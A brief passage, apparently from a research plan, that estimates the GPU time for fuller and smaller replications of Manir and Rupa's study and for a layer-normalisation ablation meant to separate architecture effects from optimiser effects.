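The full version would take one GPU about 24 days, roughly 50 times the 10 to 12 hours that Manir and Rupa's whole study took. Running every cell with and without layer normalisation would double the time. The smaller version would take four days and would be enough to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser on the task that most of the evidence comes from.
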